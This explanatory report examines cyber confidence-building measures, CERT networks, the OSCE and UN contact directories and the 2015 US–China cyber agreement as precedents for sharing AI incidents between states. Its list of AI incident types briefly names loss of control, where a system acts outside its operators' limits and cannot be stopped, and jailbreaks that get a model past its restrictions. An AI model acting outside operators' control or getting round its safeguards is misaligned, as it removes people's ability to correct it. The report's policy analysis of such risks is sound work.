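# Cyber confidence-building measures and CERT channels as precedents for sharing AI incidents between states

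## What confidence-building measures, emergency teams and AI incidents are

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, by which states inform or contact each other to reduce the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. Governments developed such measures for armies and nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since 2013 they have also applied them to computer networks by exchanging lists of officials to call, opening hotlines, holding regular talks, and connecting the national teams that deal with computer emergencies. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence, and the cyber measures are the closest evidence of how it might work.

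Suppose engineers at a power company find unfamiliar code in the network that runs the grid. The code has done no damage, but it sends data to a server in a rival country, and some of its file names are in that country's language. Pleil (2025) notes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that states sometimes plant code in an adversary's systems well before any open conflict, and that outsiders can hardly tell this "prepositioning" from ordinary espionage. The file names may also be meant to mislead investigators. In a false-flag operation, one attacker imitates another by reusing its code, leaving foreign words in the files or working through a hijacked server.

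The government now has to decide whom to call. It could ask the rival's technical team to look at the server, ask a named official in the rival's foreign ministry for an explanation, or use a hotline between leaders. It could also call nobody and make a public accusation. If it sends a message, it has to decide how much to say, because enough detail to help the other side search its networks also shows it what the defenders can detect. The danger is that one government mistakes spying for preparation for an attack and responds accordingly. So far, states have guarded against this danger without experiencing it, and Pleil adds that no false-flag operation has yet escalated into conflict.

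### Confidence-building measures and their neighbours

States used confidence-building measures before the term existed. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their leaders, a pair of telegraph circuits, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to Puscas in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. In 1972 they added an agreement on incidents at sea, with notices of naval exercises. The term entered diplomacy with the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which 35 states from both blocs and the neutral countries adopted in Helsinki. They wanted to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation" where a state lacked timely information about its neighbours' military activities. A state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops would tell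 the others at least 21 days ahead, giving its purpose, area, forces and dates, and could invite observers. These measures all rested on "a voluntary basis". Verification came later, with the Stockholm Document of 1986 and the on-site inspections of the Vienna Document of 1990.

A notice of this kind works because the neighbours can compare it with what they see. If 30,000 soldiers appear at the place and time given in the notice, the neighbours have one less reason for alarm, and a large movement without a notice stands out more. A CBM does nothing against a government that wants a war, but, according to Pleil, it can slow an escalation that neither side intended.

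The cyber versions have the same purpose. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a chapter for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes them as measures that states agree on to reduce misunderstandings, misperceptions and other sources of tension over their use of information technology. The United Nations and regional bodies in Europe, the Americas, Asia and West Africa have each adopted a list of these measures.

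Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are easy to confuse with treaties in diplomatic documents. Unlike a treaty, a CBM is only politically binding. A government that ignores one damages its reputation and strains its relations with other states, but it breaks no legal obligation.

A norm of responsible behaviour is also voluntary, but it concerns what states do with their computers, while a cyber CBM mostly concerns what states tell each other. Norms guide responsible conduct and do not change binding international law, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*, a summary of a UN working group's 2021 conclusions. A group of experts that reported to the United Nations in the same year dealt with norms, international law and CBMs under separate headings. The distinction is less clear for military CBMs. Puscas counts "constraint" measures as CBMs, and her example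 is a limit on how often European states may hold very large exercises. None of her cyber examples restrains conduct in this way.

A verification regime lets one state check what another has told it, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections do at nuclear sites. States have adopted cyber CBMs without one. Pleil gives several reasons: nobody can count malware like tanks, since anyone can copy it in seconds; attackers, defenders and spies use the same tools; and inspectors would need access to national systems, which might expose weaknesses in them. A government that receives a message about a cyber incident therefore has to trust it or check it against what its own experts can see.

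### Emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security incidents, analyses them, helps victims stop the damage and recover, and warns others at risk. Many teams instead call themselves computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which means the same thing, because the first CERT registered its name as a trademark.

That first team was set up after a worm, or self-copying program, accidentally paralysed machines across the United States. Robert Tappan Morris had released it on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. Skierka, Morgus and colleagues (2015), in *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers*, recount that Morris anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but too late to help. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, describes the response as isolated and uncoordinated, with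 much duplicated work and conflicting fixes. Fifteen days after the worm's release, an institute at Carnegie Mellon University opened a coordination centre, under contract to the Pentagon's research agency, to spread warnings quickly and put experts in touch with each other. More teams followed, and differences in language, time zone and conventions soon caused problems between them. In 1990 eleven of the teams founded FIRST to share information, and by March 2015 it had 320 member teams.

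Most teams serve a limited group, called their constituency: one bank, one university, the customers of one software maker, or one industry. A national CERT handles incidents for a whole country. Some national teams began outside government. AusCERT, founded in 1993 and at first funded by three Australian universities, acted as Australia's national team until 2010. From the late 1990s, as computer security rose on the political agenda, more and more governments set up national teams or took charge of existing ones. Morgus, Skierka and colleagues (2015) call this an important trend in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response*.

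The case for a national team is largely practical. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise argues in its *Maturity Framework for national CSIRTs* that incidents cross borders, so responding to them depends on international cooperation. A technician in Tokyo who sees an attack coming from a server in Accra needs a single contact in Ghana, which the national team provides. The team can also collect reports from the whole country and may help victims who have no other team to turn to.

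Most CERT responders put stopping the incident and helping the victim first, and they can do much of that without knowing who the attacker is. As diplomats took more interest in CERTs, Skierka and colleagues saw a risk that measures meant to build confidence among officials could damage the trust that technicians in different countries already had in each other.

### Flaws, traces and blame

Such teams share two kinds of technical information. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker can exploit, such as the one that let the intruder into the power company's system. If the maker has not yet fixed the flaw, it is a zero-day. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that lets others detect the same intrusion, such as the address of the foreign server or the fingerprint of the strange code in the power company's case. Sharing an indicator mainly exposes the intruder's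 tools, while sharing a vulnerability exposes everyone who runs the same software, including the sender, until they repair it.

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an operation, and lawyers and diplomats split it further. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, offer definitions on which Chinese and European experts worked together:

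- Technical attribution uses forensic tools to establish where an operation came from, how it worked and what infrastructure it used.
- Political attribution is a declaration that a particular actor is responsible. It often rests on intelligence or on a reading of the geopolitical situation.
- Legal attribution assigns the conduct to a state under the international law of state responsibility. A state needs it before it can lawfully take countermeasures, and a political declaration is no substitute.

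A government can make a political attribution without showing its evidence. Canada's official position is that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution, according to a collection of national statements maintained by the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre. An accused government may therefore have no evidence to examine and rebut. The choice of channel can also imply an accusation. Asking a foreign CERT to look at a suspicious server does not commit the caller to a view about who is guilty, but it is harder for one foreign ministry to question another without implying guilt. Dominioni reports that during the UN talks on a worldwide contact list, some states objected to using the list for political assessments of other states' actions.

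### Sharing, reporting and response

People who propose that governments "share AI incidents" can mean quite different activities. The most useful classification of them so far is in the Frontier Model Forum's brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum is an association of AI developers whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

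The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among parties who all give and receive, without any particular event triggering it. It depends heavily on trust, and participants stop sharing if they fear that doing so will bring them a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that an event of a defined kind has happened. It runs in one direction and is usually required by law, though it can be voluntary. Incident response is the work of containing an ongoing incident and recovering from it. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates any ability to respond.

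The Forum had companies and regulators in mind, but the sorting also fits the instruments that states use for cyber incidents.

| Cyber instrument | What passes between states | Function it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges of strategies, terminology and views on threats | Documents and briefings, with no incident under way | Information sharing |
| Regular bilateral or regional dialogues | Complaints, explanations and plans | Information sharing |
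| Links between national CERTs | Indicators and vulnerabilities; requests for help during an attack | Information sharing and incident response |
| Lists of contact points | Questions and notifications about a particular incident | Incident response, and voluntary reporting where it happens |
| Hotlines between senior officials | Explanations and reassurance in a crisis | The political side of incident response |

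No instrument in the table serves incident reporting in the strict sense, because a company reports to a regulator with power over it and no state has such power over another. States can still use notification, in which one government voluntarily tells another that an incident has happened or is under way. Notification may be the part of the cyber record with the fewest examples. In Puscas's typology of existing CBMs, every example of a risk-reduction notification comes from outer space (planned manoeuvres, uncontrolled re-entries and emergencies in orbit), while the cyber examples are exchanges of views, meetings, consultations and contact points. Her list is illustrative, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but the UN's global contact list also suggests that notification is little developed. By the list's launch on 9 May 2024, 92 states had nominated a contact. Its routine test is an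 email asking contacts to confirm receipt within 24 hours, which shows that somebody will answer a message but not that any state will send one about an incident.

### AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. It helps to separate five kinds, because a government would have different reasons to reveal or conceal each.

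- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operators, who cannot promptly stop or correct it.
- Theft of model weights: an intruder copies the numerical parameters that training produced. Whoever holds them can run the model without its developer and can try to strip out its safeguards.
- Misuse by non-state actors: criminals, terrorists or others use a model for something like designing a biological agent or running a mass disinformation campaign.
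- A flaw found in a model or its safeguards: a researcher discovers, say, a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets the model past its restrictions. Nobody need have suffered harm yet. This is the closest relative of a software vulnerability.
- Use by a state: a government or its armed forces use an AI system in a way that harms or alarms another state.

The Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and help with weapons. These categories cover much of the first four kinds of incident. The companies' scheme has no separate category for use by a state, which is the kind most like the intrusions that cyber diplomacy developed in response to.

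The kinds can be hard to tell apart from outside. A state under attack from an AI system might be facing a rival government, a criminal group, or a system that its operators no longer control, so attribution has to allow for the possibility that nobody intended the attack. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) use a case from 1988 to show how human and machine error can combine. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the aircraft as military and later as civilian, but the crew kept to the first identification. They suggest that hotlines could help clarify "who" or "what" was responsible for an escalation.

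Their paper records a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, and the comparison between AI incidents and the older instruments draws heavily on it. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society looked for CBMs that would suit large general-purpose models. Their list started with crisis hotlines and incident sharing, and also included joint exercises, published descriptions of what each model can do, and labels for AI-generated content. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, especially at sea and in the air. The workshop participants extended this idea to civilian models and suggested that a body for responding to AI incidents could resemble a CERT.

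The participants could not settle which model behaviours would count as an incident, why a party would join, or how it could report accurately while protecting its intellectual property and its users' privacy. They set cyber risks aside because they thought the subject deserved its own forum, so their discussion uses the CERT as a model for incident sharing but does not examine how well CERTs have worked between hostile states. Puscas is more cautious about using existing measures as models. She thinks states might well begin with a single-purpose measure, such as a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, but warns that existing CBMs may serve as templates only to a limited extent because AI is so complex and has so many uses.

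## The OSCE's sixteen cyber measures and its contact network

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) was the first multilateral organisation to adopt CBMs for computer networks. Its 57 participating states include Russia, the United States, Canada, nearly all of Europe and the Central Asian republics, but not China. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In April 2012 they set up an informal working group on the risk of conflict from information and communication technologies (ICTs). On 3 December 2013 they adopted eleven measures to make states more transparent to each other (Decision 1106), and on 10 March 2016 they added five "co-operative" measures (Decision 1202).

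The second agreement came two years after Russia annexed Crimea. According to the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016), the journal of that day's session, the delegations adopted the five measures before debating "ongoing aggression against Ukraine". The American delegation had chaired the working group that drafted the measures. Russia's delegation told the meeting that consensus on such questions was possible "regardless of the political situation".

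How the states negotiated is part of the explanation. Hitchens and Gallagher (2018) point out in *Building Confidence in the Cybersphere* that the OSCE worked largely in closed sessions and focused on practical steps, while the parallel talks at the United Nations were more public and more contentious. The negotiators also avoided a quarrel over vocabulary. Russia and China speak of "information security", which for them includes a government's right to control political content, an idea Western governments reject. The OSCE settled on the clumsy phrase "cyber/ICT security", which Pleil calls a pragmatic compromise.

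Consensus was also easier because every government kept control over what it would do. Fourteen of the sixteen measures contain the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". States will share their views on cyber threats, for example, but the "extent of such information will be determined by the providing Parties". The exceptions are CBM 5, a promise to use the OSCE as a forum, and CBM 11, under which national experts meet at least three times a year. According to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, all 57 states have made a political commitment to the sixteen measures. Like other CBMs, the measures are not legally binding.

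Governments could also attach an interpretative statement, a formal note on how they understood a text they had just accepted. Russia attached one to the 2013 decision, saying it would be guided by non-interference in states' internal affairs and by states' sovereign right to govern the internet in their own information space (OSCE, 2013). In 2016 it stressed that the new measures were voluntary, that states had the key role in protecting critical networks, and that sensitive information should travel through protected channels. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) presented these points as the main elements of Russia's approach. The American delegation said that it would be guided by the value of the internet for human rights, and that companies and civil society should have a say in governing it. Both governments could accept the same sixteen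 measures while still disagreeing about who should control the internet.

### The measures by function

The sixteen measures fall into four groups according to what a state has to do.

- Talking during an incident (CBMs 3, 8, 10 and 13): states name contact points, consult each other when an incident causes tension, and use protected channels to do so.
- Explaining themselves in quieter times (CBMs 1, 4, 7 and 9): states share their views of the threats, their strategies and organisation, their policies for keeping the internet open and secure, and their definitions of technical terms. They planned a first exchange by October 2014 and one every year after that.
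- Meeting and working together (CBMs 2, 5, 11 and 12): experts meet regularly, national agencies cooperate, and states hold workshops and exchange experience.
- Putting their own house in order (CBMs 6, 14, 15 and 16): states pass laws that allow cooperation against cybercrime, work with private companies, protect critical infrastructure, and encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities.

Most of the measures are slow background work. Only those in the first group are meant for use in the hours after a government finds an intruder in its networks.

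### What happens in an incident

When the OSCE began turning the text into a procedure, Radicevic (2018), who worked on the measures there, described CBMs 3, 8 and 13 as a single crisis consultation mechanism in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*. He thought the first few hours of an incident were the most important and the most prone to confusion and mistaken blame. Pleil adds CBM 10 because it provides a secure network for the other three.

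In the earlier example, a power company's engineers found unfamiliar code. If the company's country and the rival both belong to the OSCE, the company's government would start with CBM 8 and look up the rival in an online directory that the OSCE's secretariat maintains. States typically list a technical contact in the national CERT and a policy contact in the foreign ministry, and they are supposed to report any change within thirty days. CBM 8 also asks states to arrange rapid communication at the policy level, so that a concern can reach the people responsible for national security.

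While its experts analyse the code, the government can look at what the rival has published through the OSCE about its cyber policies and capabilities. Radicevic suggests that if the attack does not fit that information, it becomes more likely that someone else routed it through the rival's territory. This seems to be the weakest step in the procedure, because a government with a secret programme for attacking power grids would be unlikely to have disclosed it.

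The government then writes to its counterpart. It can use one of nine standard templates that the states have developed under CBM 13, for purposes such as reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern or asking for consultations. It can send the message through the OSCE Communications Network, a computer system linking the capitals, which the states approved for cyber matters in 2017. Most of the states are now connected to it. The sender decides how much to reveal. It could give the address of the suspicious server and ask whether the rival's CERT recognizes it, without explaining how its own engineers found the code.

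If that does not settle the matter, the government can ask for consultations under CBM 3, which the states hold "on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level". It can ask for an explanation or for help, or ask the rival to stop the activity. Pleil notes that this suits a government that does not want to accuse anyone publicly, whether for political reasons or because an accusation would expose its capabilities and weaknesses.

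Decision 1202 does not require a rival government to answer a request. It sets no deadline for a reply, no duty to investigate and no next step for a government that hears nothing. Germany and Switzerland have since led work on a clearer procedure for requests, but the measure remains voluntary. A government that gets no answer can try another contact or raise the matter in the working group, where it and its rival both have seats. Radicevic also thinks the OSCE could mediate. All of these options depend on the rival's willingness to talk.

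Silence is also hard to interpret, since there are no visible troop movements to check it against. A government that does not answer a question about a server may be guilty, may be investigating, or may not have received the message because its contact changed jobs. Regular tests of the contact list make the last explanation less likely.

### The record in numbers

In 2015 only about 60 per cent of the states had named a contact. By 2023, 56 of the 57 had, according to the OSCE's booklet for the tenth anniversary of the first measures. Pleil credits the increase to years of persuasion and training by the OSCE's secretariat. The contacts have met every year since 2019, and some have visited each other's countries, including some that are not political friends.

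The secretariat has run "communications checks" since 2016 and now holds them twice a year. In the simplest checks, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details. In harder ones, they have 48 hours to work through a fictional cross-border incident, using the templates and sometimes consulting other agencies or states. The secretariat then reports participation and response times to the states without naming anyone. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall but gives no percentage.

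The OSCE's most frequently quoted figure is the share of states that have carried out at least one of the sixteen measures, which rose from 61 per cent in 2015 to 98 per cent in 2022. This figure gives little indication of how many measures each state has carried out. Ninety-eight per cent of the 57 participating states is 56, the same number as have named a contact, so naming a contact could account for the whole figure. When the share stood at 91 per cent, Radicevic reported that the average implementation rate across all sixteen measures was only around 40 per cent.

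In 2017 the states decided to stop adding measures for the time being and work on the ones they had. The following year the chair of the working group started the "Adopt-a-CBM" scheme, in which one or more states take charge of a measure. The adopters write a paper on how to carry it out, send questionnaires to other states, and organise workshops or exercises. Germany and Switzerland adopted CBM 3, the United States adopted CBM 13, and Serbia adopted CBM 9, on terminology. By October 2023, 23 states had adopted nine of the measures between them. Pleil counted 26 adopters and eleven measures at the end of 2025, though not every adopter makes its role public.

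In a December 2025 study, Pleil used documents and expert interviews to rate each measure as not implemented, implemented but not widely, widely implemented, or impossible to judge for lack of data. Her ratings describe what states have done, and she does not claim to measure whether it reduced tension.

| Measure | Subject | Pleil's rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM 3 | Consultations over an incident | Widely implemented | Exercises in 2024 and 2025; no real case |
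| CBM 8 | Contact points | Widely implemented | All but one state have named at least one |
| CBM 10 | Use of OSCE platforms and network | Widely implemented | More and more states exchange information there, mainly threat reports |
| CBM 13 | Protected channels | Widely implemented | Nine templates; most states connected |
| CBM 1 | Views on threats | Not widely | Only some states use the secure network regularly |
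| CBM 4 | Policies for an open, secure internet | Not widely | Few activities aimed at the measure itself |
| CBM 7 | Strategies and organisation | Widely implemented | Over 200 documents online by 2019; use has since declined somewhat |
| CBM 9 | Terminology | Widely implemented as a glossary | Over 2,000 terms; no further attempt at common definitions |
| CBM 2 | Cooperation between national agencies | Too little data | Joint exercises contribute indirectly |
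| CBM 5 | The OSCE as a forum | Widely implemented | Workshops, training and exercises |
| CBM 11 | Regular expert meetings | Widely implemented | Up to four a year; three required |
| CBM 12 | Regional workshops and exchanges | Not widely | Training for small groups of states since 2017; needs a lot of money and staff |
| CBM 6 | Laws for cooperation on cybercrime | Widely implemented | 85 per cent of states have signed or joined the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, or have an invitation to join |
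| CBM 14 | Partnerships with companies | Widely implemented, largely indirectly | Many national strategies include them |
| CBM 15 | Critical infrastructure | Widely implemented, largely indirectly | 35 states have, or are developing, a scale for the severity of incidents |
| CBM 16 | Reporting of vulnerabilities | Not widely | Few states have a national policy |

Eleven of the sixteen measures receive the highest rating, but for very different kinds of implementation. Pleil calls implementation explicit when a state acts in order to carry out a measure, as when states hold the expert meetings they agreed to. She calls it implicit when a state does something for domestic reasons that happens to serve the same purpose, as when states joined the 2001 Budapest Convention to fight cybercrime. Without the implicit cases, CBMs 6, 14 and 15 would look much weaker.

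CBM 3 has a different problem, because its rating is based on a procedure and two exercises, which may not show how states would act in a real crisis. They do help states prepare, and according to Pleil, the participating states engaged constructively in the 2024 exercise. But officials in a simulated crisis have nothing to hide and face no angry public at home.

### Real incidents and the war in Ukraine

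The secretariat does not track how often states actually use the directory, so the evidence comes from governments that chose to disclose their use. Pleil found three such governments. Kazakhstan asked another state for information through the network during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn the other states of malicious activity against hospitals. Germany has used it since May 2022 to report major incidents, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia.

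The Czech and German messages were warnings and reports to the other states. The Kazakh request comes closest to the case the states designed the mechanism for, but Pleil mentions no quarrel between the two governments. On the public evidence, no state has used the network to confront another it suspected of an attack, though governments may have done so in secret.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the hardest test the measures have faced. Within weeks, Denmark's representative at the United Nations said that the invasion, including Russia's "use of malicious cyber operations", ran directly counter to confidence-building. CBM 3 covers such operations by one OSCE state against another, but Pleil records no consultations. Russia had already chosen war, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

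The working group nevertheless kept meeting, the contacts held their annual conferences, and the secretariat helped Ukraine and Moldova with their scales for judging how serious an incident is. Germany said that it had begun to report more incidents because of "heightened geopolitical tensions in the OSCE area". Pleil describes cooperation in other parts of the organisation as blocked. Russia has accused Western states of destroying the OSCE, and Holland replied in *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE*, a British statement to the organisation, that Russia alone was responsible for repeated and serious violations of its principles. The cyber measures have survived a collapse in relations that stopped much other cooperation, but mostly in the form of meetings, training and exercises.

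### Words, practice and dialogue

Hitchens and Gallagher criticized the measures in 2018, writing that voluntary agreements are worth little unless states carry them out and that vague language had "crippled" implementation. They also blamed concerns about national security and privacy, and the complicated relations between governments and private companies. They thought implementation was weakest in sharing information about threats in advance and in cooperating on investigations, especially in identifying the perpetrators. These are also the kinds of help a government would most want from a rival during an incident.

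They did credit the OSCE with firmer wording than the United Nations. In 2013 a UN group of experts recommended that states "should consider exchanging information on national points of contact", while under the OSCE's CBM 8 they "will nominate" one. What states have done since suggests that the difference matters. CBMs 8 and 11 each set a specific task that anyone can check, and states have carried out both almost completely. CBM 4 only asks states to share information on what they have done for an open and secure internet, and few have done much beyond what they would have done anyway.

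Pleil shares part of the criticism. She concludes that the measures were easier to formulate than to implement, because negotiators sought wording everyone could accept and left the details for later. But she objects to judging the measures only by their visible products. Nobody can count the incidents that did not escalate because two officials knew each other. Talking is the whole purpose of some measures and a useful by-product of others. She argues that in tense times, keeping a channel open may be worth more than any new achievement on paper.

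The defence that dialogue itself counts as success has some merit, but it is hard to test because every meeting then succeeds, even one at which nobody says anything important. It is most convincing for the contact network, since an official is more likely to trust a late-night message from someone they met in Vienna. It is much less convincing for consultations between a victim state and the state it suspects, because years of friendly meetings have not yet produced a publicly known case.

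### The United Nations' global directory

The UN directory, which opened in May 2024, was partly meant for the many countries that belong to no regional network. UN experts had recommended national contact points in 2013, but the member states did not all agree on a global list until 2022. Like the OSCE's list, the directory contains technical and diplomatic contacts, and many governments have put the same people on both. It is a password-protected website that carries no messages, so states use it to find each other and then talk through whatever channel they agree on.

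UN members described the exchange in more detail than the OSCE's decisions do. A government with a question calls or emails the contact, describes the incident as fully as it can, says how urgent the matter is, and names the channel and the agency it wants to use. The recipient should answer at once if possible. Otherwise it should say it will look into the matter and, where appropriate, when it expects to reply. Both sides keep the exchange confidential and may pass information to others only if both agree.

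The directory had 92 states at its launch. By February 2025 it had 116 states and nearly 300 individual contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a report on a session of the UN working group. By the middle of that year it had about 120 states, which left more than seventy UN members without a contact. The UN's disarmament office tests the directory twice a year. Pleil, citing the office's user guide, says contacts have 48 hours to confirm receipt, rather than the 24 mentioned earlier. In the two tests of 2024, between 60 and 70 per cent replied, a poor result given that they only had to confirm receipt. In March 2025 the contacts also took part in a first online exercise, which simulated the use of the directory across time zones.

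The directory has already drawn complaints of overuse, which its designers might not have expected. In December 2024 France asked other governments not to exploit or overuse it. Two months later Germany, in a joint statement with France, complained that identical requests kept arriving about an alleged malicious cyber activity, even though the sender had repeatedly been told clearly how to seek a remedy. Germany said the aim seemed to be "spamming our cybersecurity agencies", which were trying to answer in good faith. Pleil does not name the sender. This is the closest thing in the public record to a dispute conducted through a contact list. A government can use such a channel to harass another or to build up a file of accusations, and a small technical team that has to answer every request may start to ignore them.

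The working group that created the directory finished its work in July 2025 and handed over to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. Several governments had asked for standard templates like those of the OSCE, and the UN secretariat had drafted some, but states had not agreed on them when Pleil published her study in December. At the start of 2026, the directory therefore had contacts for about three-fifths of the UN's members but no standard message template. It was also the only one of the UN's eight cyber CBMs that states had taken substantial steps specifically to carry out.

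## The 2015 US–China cyber agreement

China does not belong to the OSCE, and the United Nations did not open its directory until 2024, so in 2015 the United States and China had to build their own channel. On 25 September, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama announced that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and that neither would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The promise to answer requests resembles the OSCE's measures, but the promise not to steal goes further because it limits what a government does with its own hackers. The two promises should be assessed separately, since a government could keep either one while breaking the other.

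### Pressure before the summit

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing business secrets on a huge scale. They accepted that every state spies for its own security, and objected only to spying that helps companies beat foreign competitors. When China was suspected of stealing 22 million people's data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of US government employees, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (Segal, 2022), testimony to a congressional commission, says Chinese officials never seem to have embraced the distinction. After Edward Snowden revealed how widely the United States spied, they called the American complaints hypocritical.

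The US government at first hesitated to accuse China publicly, partly because doing so would reveal its technical methods. That changed in 2013, when the security firm Mandiant blamed a Chinese army unit for attacks on 115 companies in the United States. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers from the unit with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. The two governments then had no official high-level contact on the subject for more than a year, according to *What Does the Future Hold for China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace?*, an article from ICAS, a Washington research institute.

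In April 2015 Obama added a financial threat by signing an order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone it found responsible for significant theft of trade secrets by computer. That summer the press reported that the administration was ready to use the order against Chinese state companies and senior officials. On 16 September, eight days before Xi reached Washington, Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, notes that by mid-October the Treasury had not used the order against anyone.

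Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recalled in *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* that the two sides still had no deal two days before the presidents met. He thought the threat of sanctions had played a key part in changing China's position, and that the indictments had hurt more than most American commentators believed. He also reported that White House officials expected some backsliding because the leverage they had gained from the summit would not last.

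### What the two governments promised

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), released on the day of the announcement, contains four commitments.

- Requests: each side will give timely answers when the other asks for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. It will cooperate, as far as its own laws allow, with requests to investigate crimes, collect electronic evidence and stop malicious activity coming from its territory.
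- Restraint: neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".
- Norms: the two sides will work on rules for state behaviour, and will set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Dialogue: ministers will meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, and will establish a hotline.

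The agreement prohibits theft for commercial advantage, so Chinese intelligence would break it by stealing a jet engine design to help a state-owned manufacturer compete, but not by stealing the same design for the air force. The words "knowingly support" add a further condition, because a government can say it knew nothing about a private hacker. The agreement also does not cover spying on other governments, as in the OPM case, or placing code in critical infrastructure, which later became a serious dispute with the Volt Typhoon campaign.

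The Chinese army was not part of the dialogue. The fact sheet lists the internet regulator and the ministries responsible for the police, state security and justice. Lewis attributed most hacking against the United States to the army, and wrote that some local units stole commercial secrets to sell for private income. American negotiators asked for regular talks between the two militaries but did not get them. An American request about an army hacker would therefore go to civilian officials, who might have little power over him.

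Neither side could inspect the other. To tell whether China was keeping its promise, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence and on what security companies saw in their customers' networks.

### From a request to the hotline

In 2013, the FBI had little hope of an answer when it asked China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, for help investigating cyber theft from American companies. It sent the ministry eleven requests for aid that year and, according to Lewis, received responses to two. After the 2015 agreement, the two sides set up a point of contact and a designated email address. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, counts this among the practical improvements.

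At their first meeting, in December 2015, the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. The official summary, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), gives neither the list of contents nor the deadline. But the guidelines went further than the OSCE's consultation measure, which sets no time for a reply.

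The Chinese police would then investigate under Chinese law and report back "as appropriate". If they did not answer, or if the matter was urgent, the Americans could use the hotline. Lynch and Johnson, the two American ministers responsible, described it in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* as a way to deal with urgent issues or with difficulties that the two sides had not otherwise resolved. It was more a way to complain about a slow answer to a police request than a way to prevent war. The hotline linked the Department of Homeland Security and the Ministry of Public Security, not the two presidents, as Chua says. Chen (2015) reported for China Daily, in *Consensus reached on cybercrime*, that it would put ministers and vice-ministers in direct contact.

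Finally, the ministers would use their next meeting to review what the fact sheet calls the "timeliness and quality of responses" to requests from both sides. The OSCE has no close equivalent. A Chinese minister who met his American counterparts twice a year could expect to hear about an unanswered request. But the review carried no penalty, so its effect depended on both sides wanting the next meeting to go well.

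### Three meetings in a year

The dialogue began on 1 December 2015, when Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson met Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, in Washington. They agreed on the guidelines and checked progress on cases the two sides had identified in September. They also planned an exercise in which officials would talk through invented incidents to learn how the other country's agencies worked. The two sides held it in April 2016 and thought it useful enough to plan another.

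In June 2016 Guo hosted the second meeting, in Beijing. Under Secretary Suzanne Spaulding co-chaired it for the United States, according to The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). The officials settled the hotline's scope, purpose and procedures in a work plan and decided to test it before September. They also agreed to share cyber threat information regularly, including more malware samples. These decisions appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016).

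There was some reason to doubt that China would answer the hotline. emptywheel's blog post *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) quotes the security scholar Herb Lin on an older line between the two militaries. The Chinese side had not answered it during several routine tests or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

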